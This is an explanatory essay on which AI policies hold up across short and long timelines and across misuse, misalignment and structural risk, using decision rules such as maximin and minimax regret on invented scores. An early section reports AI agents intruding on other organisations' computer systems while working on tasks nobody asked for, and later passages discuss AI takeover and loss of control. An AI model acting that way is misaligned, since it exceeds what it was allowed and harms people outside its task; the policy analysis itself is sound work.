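# Which AI policies help whether advanced AI comes soon or late, and whatever the main danger proves to be

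## The policies, the timelines and the three kinds of risk

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. If AI transforms the world by 2028, tighter limits may hold China back during the critical years. If the change comes in 2035, China will have had thirteen years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry. The philosopher Toby Ord warns in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that the limits may then have helped China get ahead.

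Nobody knows the timeline, meaning the time left until transformative AI arrives. Transformative AI is AI that can change civilisation as a whole, for example by doubling the pace of science or replacing most human work. Specialists also disagree about the threat model, meaning how AI would do serious harm. Governments have to choose policies before either question is settled, and many policies that suit one future could be useless or harmful in another.

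### Three kinds of risk

The division of AI's dangers into three kinds comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Analysts at the time mostly spoke of misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that a good deal of harm fit neither category, and they called this third kind structural.

Misuse is harm people cause by deliberately using AI against others. Cyberattacks are a current example. Dawn Song is one of the 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies who signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). She cites tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software vulnerabilities, and warns that without safeguards, this ability could allow attacks at scale.

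Misalignment is harm that AI systems do by pursuing goals their developers and users did not intend. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, recounts that in 2026 agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' computer systems. An intrusion counts as misalignment if the agent commits it while working on a task and nobody asked it to. The older term "accident" is broader because it also covers errors such as a self-driving car misreading the road.

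Structural risk is harm from the way AI changes incentives, power and livelihoods, even when no one misuses it and AI systems behave as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of nuclear deterrence. If AI makes it much easier to track missiles and submarines, a state that fears losing its ability to strike back has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims are purely defensive and no AI system takes part in the fighting. Structural risk also includes job losses that occur because AI makes it cheaper to replace workers with machines.

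The three kinds of risk call for different policies. To prevent misuse, a government can try to change malicious people's motives or limit their access to the technology. To prevent accidents, it can require more care and competence from engineers. But changing any one actor's behaviour may do little to reduce structural risk, because other actors face the same pressures.

In practice, the three kinds of risk overlap. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later established that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking, partly because they feared that a jumpy car would look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. A company that releases a misaligned AI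 system because a rival is about to release its own would repeat the pattern on a larger scale. *Pacing the Frontier* describes that pressure from the inside, saying that intense competition discourages each company and each country from slowing down alone.

Sorting mixed cases therefore requires a convention. Harm counts as misalignment if a system with unintended goals causes it, whatever led the developer to release the system. Harm counts as structural only if it would have happened even with obedient systems and no malicious users. A policy that reduces competitive pressure can thus count as reducing misalignment risk, even though it doesn't change the technology.

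### When transformative AI might arrive

Forecasts moved sharply in November 2026. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Within a week the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

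They reached these dates in several ways. Extrapolating linearly from the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which research to pursue, gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating exponentially from workers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their labour gives mid-2028. In the group's larger simulation, the runs that matched METR's estimate give a median of February 2027, or somewhat later if they must also match a slower pace in May 2026.

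All this depends heavily on one report about one company, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had assigned a probability of under 4% to an acceleration as large as the one the group now infers. A miss of that size is a good reason to move the dates, but also a reason to doubt that the new dates are precise.

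Other forecasters moved in the same direction. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. According to *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also finds many sceptics.

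Surveys give much later dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, report two medians from a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116, which was 48 years earlier than in the previous survey. Part of the 69-year gap is real, since companies take time to put a new ability to work. But the way a question is worded can also shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

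A more recent panel also expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive late. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that experts gave between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting world events, said 2047. After accounting for the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, the panel's overall chance of seeing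 it by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%.

The panel may have underestimated how fast AI is progressing. It also forecast the length of the software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. That record supports the earlier dates, though 18 months of fast progress in measurable abilities does not establish how soon the wider economy will change.

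Answers also depend on who is asked. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the frontier companies.

Several older figures still circulate and newer ones have overtaken them:

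- The superforecasters' 25% chance of AGI by 2048, which 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* includes in its review, dates from 2022, before ChatGPT.
- In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the best-known author of *AI 2027*, put his median for fully automated coding at mid-2028. The group's November forecast replaces it.
- Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported in August that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. The November forecast replaces that one as well.
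- Kokotajlo's median of 2030 for AI at the level of top experts, which Ord quotes, has also lapsed.

### Why a single year misleads a planner

Rather than pick a side in this disagreement, Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* for a broad distribution over arrival dates. His own has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. One reason he gives is that well-informed people disagree so widely that anyone with a narrow forecast must be nearly certain that most of them are wrong. The other is that many of those people, including some known for predicting early dates, have wide distributions. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's distribution peaked in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2027 to some point after 2050.

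The November revisions weaken the second reason, because the AI Futures Project now puts far more of its probability on the next thirteen months. The first reason mostly still holds. There are still sceptics, although nobody knows how the spring panel would answer after reading METR's report. It seems fair to give early arrival more weight than Ord did, while keeping some probability on much later dates.

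Ord's milestones for transformative AI include the point where AI could take over from humanity and the point where half of all people are permanently unemployable. A reader of *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a separate objection, that these are different events, each vague enough for people to dispute for years whether it has happened. Ord accepts some vagueness. He compares the threshold to a cloud on a mountain, which hikers can sensibly plan for even if they couldn't name the step at which they entered it. A vague threshold is adequate for planning, but two forecasts that use different milestones may disagree less than their dates suggest.

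Ord divided Kokotajlo's earlier distribution for when advanced AI will arrive by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. An official who planned only for the most likely term would have neglected outcomes with a combined probability of 65%. The numbers are out of date, but planning for a single year or term has the same problem under any forecast this spread out.

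A forecast of a single year can also change quickly. Nikola Jurkovic, a forecaster of AI progress, based *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* on a median of 2027 for AGI. In February 2026 he moved it to the end of 2029 because his predictions for 2025 had been somewhat too bullish. By 17 November, according to his later note on the piece, it was back at about the end of 2027. Any programme based on his median would have had to revise its plans twice.

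The best advice can depend heavily on when advanced AI arrives. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) suggests that superintelligence may arrive in early 2028. He urges most non-technical people in AI safety to drop work that will not produce results within six to twelve months, and to press AI companies or the state of California for a pause or something close to it. Ord, by contrast, thinks specialists may already be neglecting work that needs five years or more. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a five-year project keeps roughly 80% of its expected value. The AI Futures Project puts the probability that AI could beat top experts before the end of 2027 at 35–65%, and on those estimates most of the project's value might be lost. Both pieces of advice are reasonable given their timelines, but a government cannot know which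 timeline is right.

Naming a year is also politically risky, because most people hear it as a promise and take the forecaster less seriously if the year passes without the predicted event. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

### The policies and the six cases

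Most of the current debate is about eight policies or groups of related policies. Several concern frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) or compute (the computing work used to train or run a model).

- Compute reporting requires developers to tell a government how much compute they use for their largest models.
- Mandatory evaluations require developers to have their models tested for dangerous abilities and tendencies.
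- Safety nets give income, retraining or other support to people whose work AI replaces.
- Antitrust law limits how far AI companies may merge, dominate a market or make agreements with rivals.
- Export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips, and of the machines that make them, to certain countries.
- Open-weight rules govern whether a developer may publish a model's trained parameters for anyone to download, run and alter.
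- National AI projects put a government in charge of building frontier AI, or make it the main funder.
- Pacing deliberately delays the development of AI above a given level of capability.

Two timelines and three kinds of risk give six cases for judging each policy. Short timelines mean that advanced AI arrives within about three years of December 2026, and long timelines mean that it is more than ten years away. In each case one kind of risk dominates, but the others may also be present.

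| | Misuse | Misalignment | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | Attackers gain very capable AI while today's defences are still in place. | A company automates its own research and loses control of the systems that result. | Work and military power shift within a few years, under today's laws and mostly today's leaders. |
| Long timelines | Dangerous abilities spread gradually to many people as models become cheaper. | Systems built by methods not yet invented, perhaps at companies not yet founded, pursue unintended goals. | Unemployment, market power and rivalry between states build up over a decade or more. |

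The cases leave out timelines between three and ten years, where Ord's distribution puts about a third of its probability. A policy that does well in both the short and long cases will probably do well in between. A policy that helps if advanced AI comes soon but does harm if it comes late, as export controls might, must switch from helpful to harmful at some arrival date between the two, and nobody can say in which year. The cases also have no probabilities attached, so comparing policies across them requires a decision rule.

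Because pacing changes the timeline itself, a "short" timeline for that policy means that transformative AI would arrive soon if nobody slowed it down. Otherwise, a successful pause would move the world from the top row of the table to the bottom one, and the years gained would not count in pacing's favor.

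## How to judge a policy against many possible futures

Suppose a government has the money and political support for only one of three AI policies. It can build evaluator capacity, which means hiring and equipping public experts to test AI models. It can introduce strict licensing, which means requiring a permit to train a frontier model. Or it can break up the largest AI developers. The table below shows invented scores for each policy in three futures. The scores include each policy's cost. Zero is the result of doing nothing, and a negative score means the policy makes things worse.

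| | Short timelines, misalignment | Misuse | Long timelines, concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator capacity | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Strict licensing | 9 | 4 | −4 |
| Breaking up the largest developers | −5 | −3 | 8 |

The reasoning behind the scores is roughly that a licensing authority could stop a company from racing ahead with a system it can't control, but over ten or twenty years the permits might shield today's leading companies from newcomers. A break-up would spread power more widely, but more companies would be racing one another in the critical years. Evaluators help in every future, but only a little. These claims can reasonably be disputed, but the example is only meant to show how the same scores can support different choices.

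### Four decision rules

Write $u_{ij}$ for the score of policy $i$ in future $j$. The least controversial rule is dominance. Policy $i$ dominates policy $k$ if $u_{ij} \geq u_{kj}$ in every future and $u_{ij} > u_{kj}$ in at least one. Nobody who accepts the scores has a reason to adopt a dominated policy, whatever they believe about timelines. Building capacity dominates doing nothing, because all three of its scores are above zero. Planners call such a policy "no-regret", meaning it is worth adopting in every future they considered. But none of the three policies dominates another, so the government needs a further rule to choose among them.

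The standard approach in economics is to give each future a probability $p_j$ and choose the policy with the highest expected value, $\sum_j p_j u_{ij}$. If each future has a probability of one third, licensing has an expected value of 3.0, capacity 2.7 and the break-up 0.

Maximin selects the policy whose worst score is highest, $\max_i \min_j u_{ij}$, and needs no probabilities. The worst scores are 2 for capacity, −4 for licensing and −5 for the break-up, so by this rule the government should build capacity.

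Minimax regret also uses no probabilities, but it compares policies with one another within each future. A policy's regret in a future is the gap between its score and the best score any available policy achieves there. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, $\min_i \max_j (\max_k u_{kj} - u_{ij})$. In the misalignment future the best available score is 9, so capacity, which scores 2, has a regret of 7.

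| Regret | Short timelines, misalignment | Misuse | Long timelines, concentrated power | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator capacity | 7 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Strict licensing | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Breaking up the largest developers | 14 | 7 | 0 | 14 |

Capacity wins again. (The vocabulary is unfortunate here, since a "no-regret" policy can have plenty of regret in this technical sense.)

Both rules that ignore probability favour capacity, while expected value with equal weights favours licensing. The licensing result depends on the weights. Suppose the misuse future has a probability of 20% and the misalignment future has a probability of $p$, which leaves $0.8 - p$ for concentrated power. The expected value of capacity is then $3 - p$, that of licensing is $13p - 2.4$, and that of the break-up is $5.8 - 13p$. Licensing beats capacity only if $p$ is above $5.4/14$, or about 39%, and the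 break-up beats capacity only if $p$ is below about 23%. Between 23% and 39%, capacity has the highest expected value.

A threshold like this is often more useful than naming a single best policy. Forecasts of advanced AI vary so widely that no official could defend a probability of 37% against one of 41%, but many could say whether theirs is well above or well below 39%. The threshold is also harder to reach than it looks, since someone who puts 65% on short timelines would still have to believe that misalignment is the main danger in about 60% of those cases before licensing came out ahead.

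### Robust Decision Making

Operations researchers use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where people can list the plausible futures but can't rank them by likelihood. In *Tough enough?* (2022), the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad examine a method for such problems called Robust Decision Making (RDM), which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND around 2000. They also suggest adding an intermediate level of uncertainty for situations where the evidence supports a range of probabilities but no single figure. AI timelines seem to belong at this less severe level, since forecasters do give probabilities for them, though very different ones.

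Policy analysts usually begin with a forecast and look for the best policy given that forecast, whereas analysts who use RDM begin with a policy and look for the futures in which it fails. Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate this with a study from 2000 in which David Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should subsidise cleaner technology as well as tax carbon.

1. Robalino and Lempert built a computer model of an economy in which many simulated energy users choose technologies and learn from one another's experience.
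2. They chose the policies to compare: a carbon tax, a subsidy, and both together.
3. They set a plausible range for each uncertain input. For the effect of energy costs on economic growth, for example, the range for the elasticity was 0 to 0.1.
4. The possible combinations of inputs were far too many to run, so they used a search algorithm to pick out 1,611 varied but plausible ones. Each combination is one future.
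5. They ran the policies through these futures, recorded the regret, and looked for the inputs that mattered most to the result. Five stood out.
6. They searched the remaining possibilities for counterexamples. Had they found any, they could have redesigned the policies and started again.

The tax alone was hard to beat in a textbook economy. Adding the subsidy helped if energy users had different preferences and either technologies became cheaper with use or people learned about them by adopting them. Robalino and Lempert also mapped the probabilities under which each policy would be the better choice. They used the same kind of calculation as the 39% example, but with a real model. The tax and subsidy together did better whenever serious climate damage and departures from the textbook economy were both at least moderately likely.

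Later users of RDM carry out the fifth step with algorithms that search thousands of runs for the simplest description of the failures, such as "the policy fails when costs fall slowly and damage is high". The planner can then see what to repair, and often the repair is a condition built into the policy itself. For instance, Robalino and Lempert's carbon tax dropped back to its starting level in a recession. Rules with triggers apply the same idea to AI.

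Another possible fix is to combine policies, which the invented AI example rules out by assumption. If the government could adopt two policies and their scores added up, capacity and licensing together would score 11, 7 and −1, which is better than licensing alone in every future. A policy whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks in every future should be part of any package, unless it uses up money, staff or political attention that another policy needs more.

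RDM is used to find a "robust" policy, one that does acceptably well in most plausible futures even if it is best in none. Somebody has to decide what counts as acceptable, and the choice can change the result. With a limit of 7 points of regret, capacity passes in all three invented futures and licensing passes in two, but if the limit is 5, each passes in two.

### Attempts to apply these methods to AI

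Nobody appears to have published a full RDM study of AI policy, with a model, thousands of futures and a search for failures. The existing work is mostly arguments for doing such a study, along with exercises and models that cover part of one.

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes simulation as one of the most underused tools in AI governance and proposes treating regulations as hypotheses to test in a model before enacting them. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, refers to RDM by name. He argues that planning around one forecast leads to gridlock if the parties cannot agree on the forecast, or to overconfidence if they agree on one that turns out to be wrong. He proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their plans for responding to given emergencies. An independent panel would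 write the scenarios, and the registry's staff would look for gaps between the plans. This would stress-test the plans on paper, but Mengesha does not run any simulations.

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND exercises that tested people's reactions instead of models. The 119 participants, who were officials, analysts and other experts, faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, while states and other groups raced to get similar weapons. This is nearly the reverse of RDM, with many participants and a single scenario. It can show that an agency lacks some power it would need, but not whether a policy holds up when the scenario changes. An earlier report in the same series (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) offers more evidence on that question. It found that participants' advice to the US government depended on how much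 time they thought it had. Those who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. Their advice was timeline-contingent, because it was justified only if their guess about the timeline was right.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race to AGI as a series of games and finds that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and misalignment, can create conditions for cooperation. Such a model shows how rivals might respond to each other's incentives, which a table of scores leaves out, but it doesn't rank policies across many futures. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States give priority to avoiding strategic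 disaster whatever course AGI takes, and keep as many options open as possible. This is close to maximin, though the paper doesn't use scores.

The main obstacle to a quantitative study is probably the lack of historical data to test the model against. Robalino and Lempert could require each of their simulated futures to reproduce fifty years of economic growth and energy use before using it to project the next fifty. Transformative AI has no such record, so a modeller would have to guess how much a licence requirement lowers the chance of losing control of an AI system, and running the model ten thousand times would not improve that guess. The exercise could still be worth doing, since the modeller has to write down every assumption and may find that some of them conflict.

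The invented table also gives its columns the same probabilities whichever policy the government adopts, but strict licensing, like pacing, might change the timeline. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular action would change that probability. They recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how the timeline would shift under a given investment plan or diplomatic strategy. Officials need those answers as well as good scores to choose a policy.

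### What can go wrong with the rules

RDM lets planners avoid assigning probabilities to futures, but their choice of which futures to include can have the same effect. Suppose an analyst splits the concentrated-power future into two, one where a company holds the power and one where a government does, and gives both the same scores. With the four futures weighted equally, capacity now averages 2.75, the break-up 2.0 and licensing 1.25. Licensing has dropped from first place to last, although nothing about the world has changed. The split also affects a count of the futures in which each policy is acceptable. With a limit of 5 points of regret, capacity and licensing tied before the split, but now capacity passes in three of the four futures and licensing in two. Splitting the misalignment future instead would have favored licensing.

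Adding a duplicate column doesn't affect maximin or minimax regret, because it can't change a minimum or a maximum. But both rules are very sensitive to which futures are included. For example, if the concentrated-power column is removed, licensing dominates both of its rivals.

The general worry, as Mogensen and Thorstad put it, is that any measure of a policy's robustness seems to be an implicit probability measure, and deep uncertainty was supposed to rule those out. They think the objection may be answerable. In practice, the best defence is probably to redraw the list of futures several times and report whether the same policy still comes out best, or to openly vary the probabilities themselves, as the 39% calculation does.

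A stranger defect of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the ranking of the existing ones. Suppose we add a fourth invented policy, an emergency halt to all frontier training, with scores of 15, 0 and −10. A government following the rule would never choose the halt, because its regret in the concentrated-power future is 18. But the halt raises the best score in the misalignment future from 9 to 15, which raises the largest regret for capacity from 7 to 13. The largest regret for licensing stays at 12, so the government should now choose licensing. A lobbyist could exploit this by proposing an extreme policy that has no chance of adoption. A government does give up more by building capacity once a halt is possible, but that hardly explains why an option everyone rejects should decide between two others.

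A different complaint about preferring robust policies at all is that a policy that is mediocre everywhere may be a bad choice if one future carries most of the stakes. Someone who thinks that losing control of AI would be far worse than anything else in the table might multiply the misalignment column by ten, so that capacity scores 20 there and licensing 90. Maximin still favours capacity, and so does a count of acceptable futures with the limit at 7 and the misalignment column left at its old scale, because neither method accounts for how much is at stake. Under expected value, with misuse at 20%, licensing now overtakes capacity once the probability of the misalignment future passes 7%, rather than 39%. Minimax regret also switches to licensing, since choosing capacity would mean forgoing 70 points. The complaint is therefore a good one against maximin and simple tallies, but a weaker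 one against minimax regret.

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should settle for "good enough" in many futures rather than seek the best performance that is also robust. The defence they find most promising comes from approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable and the candidate with the most marks wins. If each future counts as a ballot, choosing the policy that is acceptable in the most futures works the same way, and may share the advantages that supporters claim for this voting system. The comparison is helpful, but voters get equal weight because they are equals, and it's hard to see why a mild and unlikely future should count as much as a likely and catastrophic one.

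Counting how many of the six cases a policy wins would therefore mean little. It is more informative to know in which case the policy fails, how badly, and how likely that case would have to be for the failure to change which policy we should choose.

### Should some futures count for more than their probability?

People who work on AI safety also debate how much weight to give each future. They argue that some futures deserve extra attention because the same effort achieves more in them, a property they call leverage. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, distinguishes the question of which timelines are likely from that of where people can have the most impact, and thinks the first has received far more attention.

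He gives several reasons to prioritise short timelines. Fewer people will have had the chance to work on the problem, so each contributes more. The companies and methods involved will be roughly those of today, which makes it easier to choose useful work. People who plan for short timelines can usually switch to a slower plan if timelines turn out long, but someone who prepared for 2040 can't go back and prepare for 2028. And early arrival may account for most of the danger even if it is unlikely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI has a 30% chance of arriving early, and that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if it arrives early and 3% if it arrives late. Early arrival then accounts for 6 percentage points of risk and late arrival for about 2.

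Delaney's reasons for focusing on longer timelines include work that can't be hurried, such as some international agreements, and the possibility that a later US administration will be more open to regulation. He also notes that someone who expects disaster almost regardless should concentrate on longer timelines, where effort could still help. This reverses the argument about where the danger lies, but the two are more compatible than they seem, because extra effort probably changes most when the odds of catastrophe are close to even, and little when it is nearly certain or nearly ruled out. Two people with the same timelines can therefore sensibly work on different futures if one puts the risk from early arrival at 20% and the other at 98%.

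On balance, Delaney thinks people should perhaps plan for the 30th percentile of their timelines, the date by which they see a 30% chance that advanced AI will have arrived. He calls this very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh an action's effects across all timelines. In a comment on his piece, a reader asks for something more concrete, a grid rating each policy's leverage as high, medium or low under each timeline, to show which actions look good under all of them.

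In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor question the case for prioritizing short timelines. Preventing an AI takeover does more good if the world that survives is a better one, so they multiply how much an effort lowers takeover risk by how valuable the future would be without a takeover. They estimate that value for three dates at which AI might fully automate AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. Both rate 2035 highest, because an early date makes it more likely that a very small group seizes power, and a late one makes it more likely that China or another authoritarian state leads. Taylor's estimates make the surviving world 29% more valuable if AI arrives in 2035 rather than 2027, and MacAskill's make it 54% more valuable. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting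 it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well clear that bar, but that funders may not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two. For work on problems other than takeover, such as preventing coups, they tentatively favour 2045. The numbers deserve little trust, since MacAskill and Taylor describe some as guesses whose reasoning they can't fully explain, and say that repeating the exercise on another day could have ranked 2027 first. Their underlying argument, that reducing one risk is worth less if another is likely to spoil the result, is more reliable.

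Leverage is also easy to count twice. In the invented table, with probabilities of 30% for misalignment, 20% for misuse and 50% for concentrated power, capacity has an expected value of 2.7 and licensing 1.5. If we double the weight of the misalignment future because of leverage, then rescale the weights to sum to one, licensing leads by 3.2 to 2.5. But licensing's score of 9 in that future was already meant to measure how much difference the policy makes there. If licensing scores 9 because effort achieves so much under short timelines, doubling the weight counts that advantage again. Extra weight is justified only for something the scores leave out.

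In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a simpler reason for leaning towards early arrival, which is that the world would be least prepared for it. He recommends hedging, by which he means giving short timelines somewhat more effort than their probability alone would warrant. He thinks we can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, because it will probably last until the events are under way, when only crude responses remain. He wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge more, but he worries that AI-safety specialists may have gone beyond hedging and begun to bet on early arrival, though he admits that it's hard to know what everyone is working on. He cares about the balance of the whole portfolio, so he thinks one person can reasonably work entirely on short timelines while another works entirely on long ones.

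Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain their best option about half the time after they account for AI timelines. The November forecasts would lower that share. MacAskill and Taylor add, in favour of hedging, that work aimed at short timelines also builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems if AI comes late. But some long-term work has to start now to be of any use later.

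Most of this advice is for individuals and charities, and only part of it applies to governments. Neglect matters less for a government licensing AI developers, because it is doing something only governments can do rather than adding a little to others' efforts. Being able to see today's companies and methods matters just as much to officials writing rules as to researchers. The argument about switching plans may even be reversed for governments. A law passed for an emergency can outlast it by decades, whereas a researcher can change projects in a month, which is why licensing scores −4 in the invented table. The ideal hedge would help a lot if AI came early and have little downside if it didn't. Evaluator capacity clearly meets the second condition, but in the misalignment future it earns only 2 of the 9 available points.

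## The case for building government knowledge and capacity first

People who want governments to build expertise before anything else argue that knowledge improves every later decision. An official who knows what the newest models can do, how fast they are improving and which jobs they are replacing is better placed to choose between strict licensing, breaking up the largest developers and leaving the industry alone, whether that choice comes in 2027 or 2040. Supporters of this view can still accept that testers and statisticians will not stop a catastrophe on their own.

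The invented scores for those policies understate this benefit because they are based on a government that chooses once and learns nothing. If the government could find out which future it faced before choosing between licensing and a break-up, it would license in the misalignment future (9 points) and the misuse future (4 points), and break up the developers in the concentrated-power future (8 points). If the three futures are equally likely, it would average 7 points, compared with 3 for licensing straight away. Economists call this 4-point difference the value of perfect information. Real agencies learn much less than this, and the gain disappears if the knowledge comes too late or nobody acts on it.

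### Clark's two lists

Jack Clark, in *Import AI 405*, an issue of his newsletter from March 2025, sorted AI policies by how they would look if his own timeline turned out to be wrong. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought powerful AI would probably arrive during the current presidential term, but he worried about policies that would pay off only in that case. Until then he had argued for four "no regret" actions, which he considered useful whether powerful AI came in 2030, 2035 or 2040:

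- building up a set of independent organisations that measure and evaluate AI systems
- getting governments to monitor the economy more closely, so that they can see the changes AI causes
- investing in chip manufacturing, electricity generation and the like
- investing more in the security of frontier developers.

He then gave three examples of more extreme actions that might make sense under very short timelines, and that people would probably regret under long ones:

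- Much tighter security at the frontier companies would reduce the danger from hackers and disloyal insiders, but it would also make work there extremely unpleasant. Over a long period it would slow technical progress, and the companies might swing away from strict security once they had found it onerous.
- Mandatory testing by third parties before release would be very costly and add friction to development. Clark feared a backlash like the one in 2024 against SB 1047, a proposed AI safety law in California.
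- Loud warnings about specific misuses, perhaps with demonstrations, might get policymakers to act. But if the misuses never came, people would take later warnings less seriously. On any timeline, the publicity might also give someone the idea.

Security and testing appear on both lists, so the lists differ mostly in how far a measure goes and whether the law requires it. This supports doing the milder version first. A law that requires independent tests will work badly if hardly anyone can run them, and a country that already has good testers can impose the requirement more easily later.

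Clark sorted his actions by timeline but not by threat model, and the case for infrastructure is weaker when threat models are considered too. Someone who mainly fears falling behind would find more chips and electricity useful at any date, but someone who mainly fears misalignment might regret having helped developers go faster. (Anthropic is also a large buyer of chips and electricity.) The case for evaluation and economic monitoring depends less on the threat model, since testers can look for dangerous cyber skills as well as unintended goals, and labour statistics can reveal structural harm.

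The regrets on the list look less serious than they did. Lifland and colleagues now warn that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. If they are right, preventing the theft would be worth a good deal of unpleasantness at work.

### Robust and timeline-contingent policies

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues make much the same division. They count four government investments as robust: deep technical expertise, a first-rate ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking trends in capability, and forums for international coordination. They expect these to last because none depends on a particular technical design. If researchers replaced today's methods with quite different ones, a government would still need people who could examine the new systems.

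Sarma and colleagues give two examples of timeline-contingent strategies. Aggressive safety requirements in the near term assume that advanced AI will arrive soon, while a wait-and-see approach to workers assumes that it will not. As the second example shows, inaction can also depend on a forecast. Sarma and colleagues ask officials to state which timeline a policy depends on and to plan for reassessing it as evidence comes in.

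A common argument for preparing early is that preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. If transformative AI comes in the early 2030s and finds governments unready, the harm could be severe and everyone will see who failed to prepare. If it comes in 2050, the apparent loss is some early spending on staff and testing that would have been useful anyway. But the harm from overpreparing is harder to see. Badly designed rules favour rich incumbents over start-ups, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Pushed far enough, the argument would justify almost any precaution, because its defender can always point to a small chance of catastrophe.

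Building government knowledge avoids most of these complaints. Hiring evaluators does not stop anyone from releasing a product, and a government can shrink an evaluation team far more easily than it can undo the break-up of a company. Not all of RAND's advice is clearly as safe. Sarma and colleagues want support for AI research and infrastructure to continue whatever the timeline, both to avoid the waste of stopping and starting and to preserve American leadership. This recommendation has the same weakness as Clark's item on chips and power.

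### What rival forecasters agreed on

Two groups with very different views of AI's future support the position, which is the best evidence that it does not depend on a particular forecast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes superintelligence arriving within a few years. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the same month, argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

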